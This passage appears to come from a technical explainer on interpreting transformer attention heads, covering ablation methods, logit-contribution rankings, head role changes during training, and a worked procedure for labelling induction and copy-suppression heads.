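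Normalisation partly compensates for removing a head, even if no other component changes. Suppose the final residual stream has a component of 4 towards the right token, half of it from one head, and a component of 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so dividing by length gives a score of 0.8 towards the right token. Without the head, the components are 2 and 3, and the score is 0.55. The score falls by 0.25, but it would have fallen by 0.4 if the divisor had stayed at 5.

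A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head has no role. If either of two heads is enough to copy a token, the copying stops only when both are removed. Researchers can check for this redundancy by removing candidate heads together. Pattern-preserving ablation also helps because it keeps backup heads and suppressing heads from changing where they attend, though normalisation and MLP layers can still compensate.

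### Comparing rankings of the same heads

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranks the same heads by where they attend and by what they write, then compares the effects of ablation. The models had to answer a question from one sentence hidden in a long text, and the answer didn't copy the sentence's key words. For example, a head might have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write towards "Yuki", the name of the person who lives beside it.

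For an answer token $y$ and an attended position $j$, their score starts from the direct logit effect

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. They add this up over the hidden sentence and subtract the average for an equally long stretch of the other text. For the comparison, they replaced $\phi_j$ with the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and kept the rest the same. The score that uses $\phi_j$ is not a weight signature, because it needs the model's activations, but it does include the OV circuit.

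The table gives the quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 after removing the top heads in each ranking.

| Model | Heads removed | Ranked by direct logit effect | Ranked by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Including what the heads write improved the ranking in three of the six models and made little difference in two others. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention ranking did better when 20 or 50 heads were removed. A head's direct logit effect excludes anything it does through later layers, so ranking by that effect won't always beat ranking by attention.

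This result may be circular, since removing heads that raise the answer's logit must lower that logit. Gema and colleagues therefore removed the lowest-ranked heads, which they say also raise the answer's logit but mostly from outside the hidden sentence, and found that this did little harm. But a head that attends to the hidden sentence and suppresses the answer would also rank low, and removing it should help, so the control may mix two kinds of head.

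The ranking was much less successful at identifying individual heads. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten when the researchers measured each head's causal effect separately. That overlap is far greater than chance would produce among hundreds of heads, but too small to justify labeling an individual head from its score. Gema and colleagues say their top heads should be understood to matter as a group.

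In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed each head of GPT-2 small in turn while the model completed repeated four-word sequences, a simple induction task. The five heads whose removal hurt performance most were three in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. None of these is one of the four induction heads in layers 5, 6 and 9 discussed earlier, and the layer 0 heads can't be induction heads because no earlier head can supply their keys.

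Induction heads may still be important for copying. GPT-2 small has several, which may compensate for one another, while many later components may depend on the output of the layer 0 heads. Huang could not show that the five heads' effect was specific to copying. The heads affected copying more than arithmetic questions, but the difference was only suggestive ($p = 0.078$) and became weaker in a larger test ($p = 0.27$).

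A comparison that also ranks the heads by a score computed from weights alone would be more useful. The closest evidence is Elhelo and Geva's finding that removing the heads with the highest OV scores destroyed some abilities and left others intact.

### Roles that move between heads

A label may also be true of a head at only one point in training. Tigges and colleagues studied this in Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens. They used different kinds of evidence for different head types:

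| Head type | Score | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction | Average attention to the relevant positions | Attention pattern |
| Name mover | How often the OV circuit puts the attended name in the top five logits | Mostly weights |
| Successor | How often the OV circuit raises the next item more than any other number, day or month in the test list | Weights |
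| Copy suppression | Share of the head's effect that remains when it can only suppress copies | Ablation |

A head counted as a name mover or a copy-suppression head in the circuit for the John and Mary task only if it scored above 10% and affected the result in path patching. Heads at the start of the circuit needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score and then a manual check.

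In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads changed roles during training while the model's performance on the tasks stayed stable. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 gained it.

The circuit also kept the same three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads pass information to the inhibition heads, the inhibition heads steer the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads write to the logits. For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected types. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed. This held in models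 with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and larger models tended to spread each role over more heads. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models on this task by lowering the wrong name, but in GPT-2 small they lowered the right one. Removing heads of the same type can therefore have opposite effects in different models, even when the heads work the same way. The evidence for stable steps comes from one task and one family of models, so it may not extend to tasks that models can solve in many ways.

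### Labelling heads in an unfamiliar model

These results suggest a procedure that uses each kind of evidence for the claim it can support.

1. **Screen by pattern.** Compute the previous-token, duplicate-token and prefix-matching scores of every head on repeated random tokens, with a start token and more than one block length. Keep a generous list, because later steps can remove false candidates but can't restore missed ones.
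2. **Test the write.** Compute how often the OV circuit puts the attended token among the ten logits it raises most, and among the ten it lowers most, using effective embeddings. Then measure the direct logit effect on real inputs. If the two disagree, the head may depend on context that the embeddings lack.
3. **Test the wiring.** Check whether the candidate's QK circuit, combined with the OV circuits of previous-token heads, matches tokens with themselves. Use a signed measure for this, not a composition score. Confirm the strongest links by path patching.
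4. **Confirm by ablation.** Remove each candidate alone and with similar heads, using both full and pattern-preserving ablation, and compare the results with those for random heads from the same layers. Use texts that played no part in choosing the heads.

The measured effect of removing a head depends on how the head is removed and which metric is used. Huang found existing code that tried to remove one head by zeroing 64 of the attention layer's 768 output coordinates. The output matrix had already mixed all 12 heads together, so the code removed a little of each. Its results had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, which zeroes the head's values before the output matrix. Huang also recommends measuring log-probabilities instead of accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying test right, so removing a head could make the correct answers much less probable without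 changing the model's answers.

Suppose the screening step finds three heads, each with a prefix-matching score of 0.6. The table lists changes in the logit of the correct repeated token. Removing random heads changes this logit by less than 0.05.

| Test | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended token among the ten most raised | 88% | 1% | 3% |
| Attended token among the ten most lowered | 0% | 82% | 2% |
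| Direct logit effect | +1.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Matches tokens through a previous-token head | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change after full ablation | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Change after pattern-preserving ablation | −1.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 |

Head 1 is an induction head, and the model relies on it. The total effect of removing it is smaller than its direct effect, so later components compensate for about 0.5. Most of this compensation disappears when attention patterns are frozen, which suggests that other heads change where they attend after Head 1 is removed. If full ablation had shown no change, Head 1 would still be an induction head, but it would be wrong to claim that the model relies on this particular head.

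Head 2 is a copy-suppression head. Its attention pattern looks like an induction head's, but it doesn't match tokens through a previous-token head. Removing it raises the correct token's logit.

Head 3 finds its target the way an induction head does, but it doesn't copy, so it fails the behavioural definition of an induction head. Its effect disappears when later heads' attention patterns are frozen, so it must work by changing where those heads attend. The evidence supports a label such as "prefix-matching head that steers later attention", and path patching could identify the heads it steers. If removing it had also left copying unchanged but harmed learning from examples, the next step would be to test it for a function vector.

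### Adjustments for recent architectures

Rotary position encodings mainly affect the third step, where the matching test must cover several distances, including some as long as those in the text. They don't change how OV scores are computed. Gema and colleagues disable a head by replacing its query with an average query before rotation, so the new query still rotates with position. The head still produces output, but it no longer uses the current text to select where to attend. This tests the head's attention more directly than its output.

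Ablating a single head is more complicated when groups of heads share key and value weights. The largest models that Sabry and Belz trained have 24 query heads in each layer but only six sets of keys and values. Four heads therefore share each $W_K$ and $W_V$, and their OV circuits differ only in $W_O$. Setting a shared value vector to zero would disable all four heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids this by zeroing one query head's slice of the input to the output matrix, after each head has applied its own attention pattern.

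Normalisation affects both the write test and the ablation. Researchers usually compute a head's direct logit effect using the final normalisation divisor from the intact run, but ablating the head changes that divisor. Repeating the ablation with the original divisor shows how much of the apparent compensation comes from the change in the divisor.
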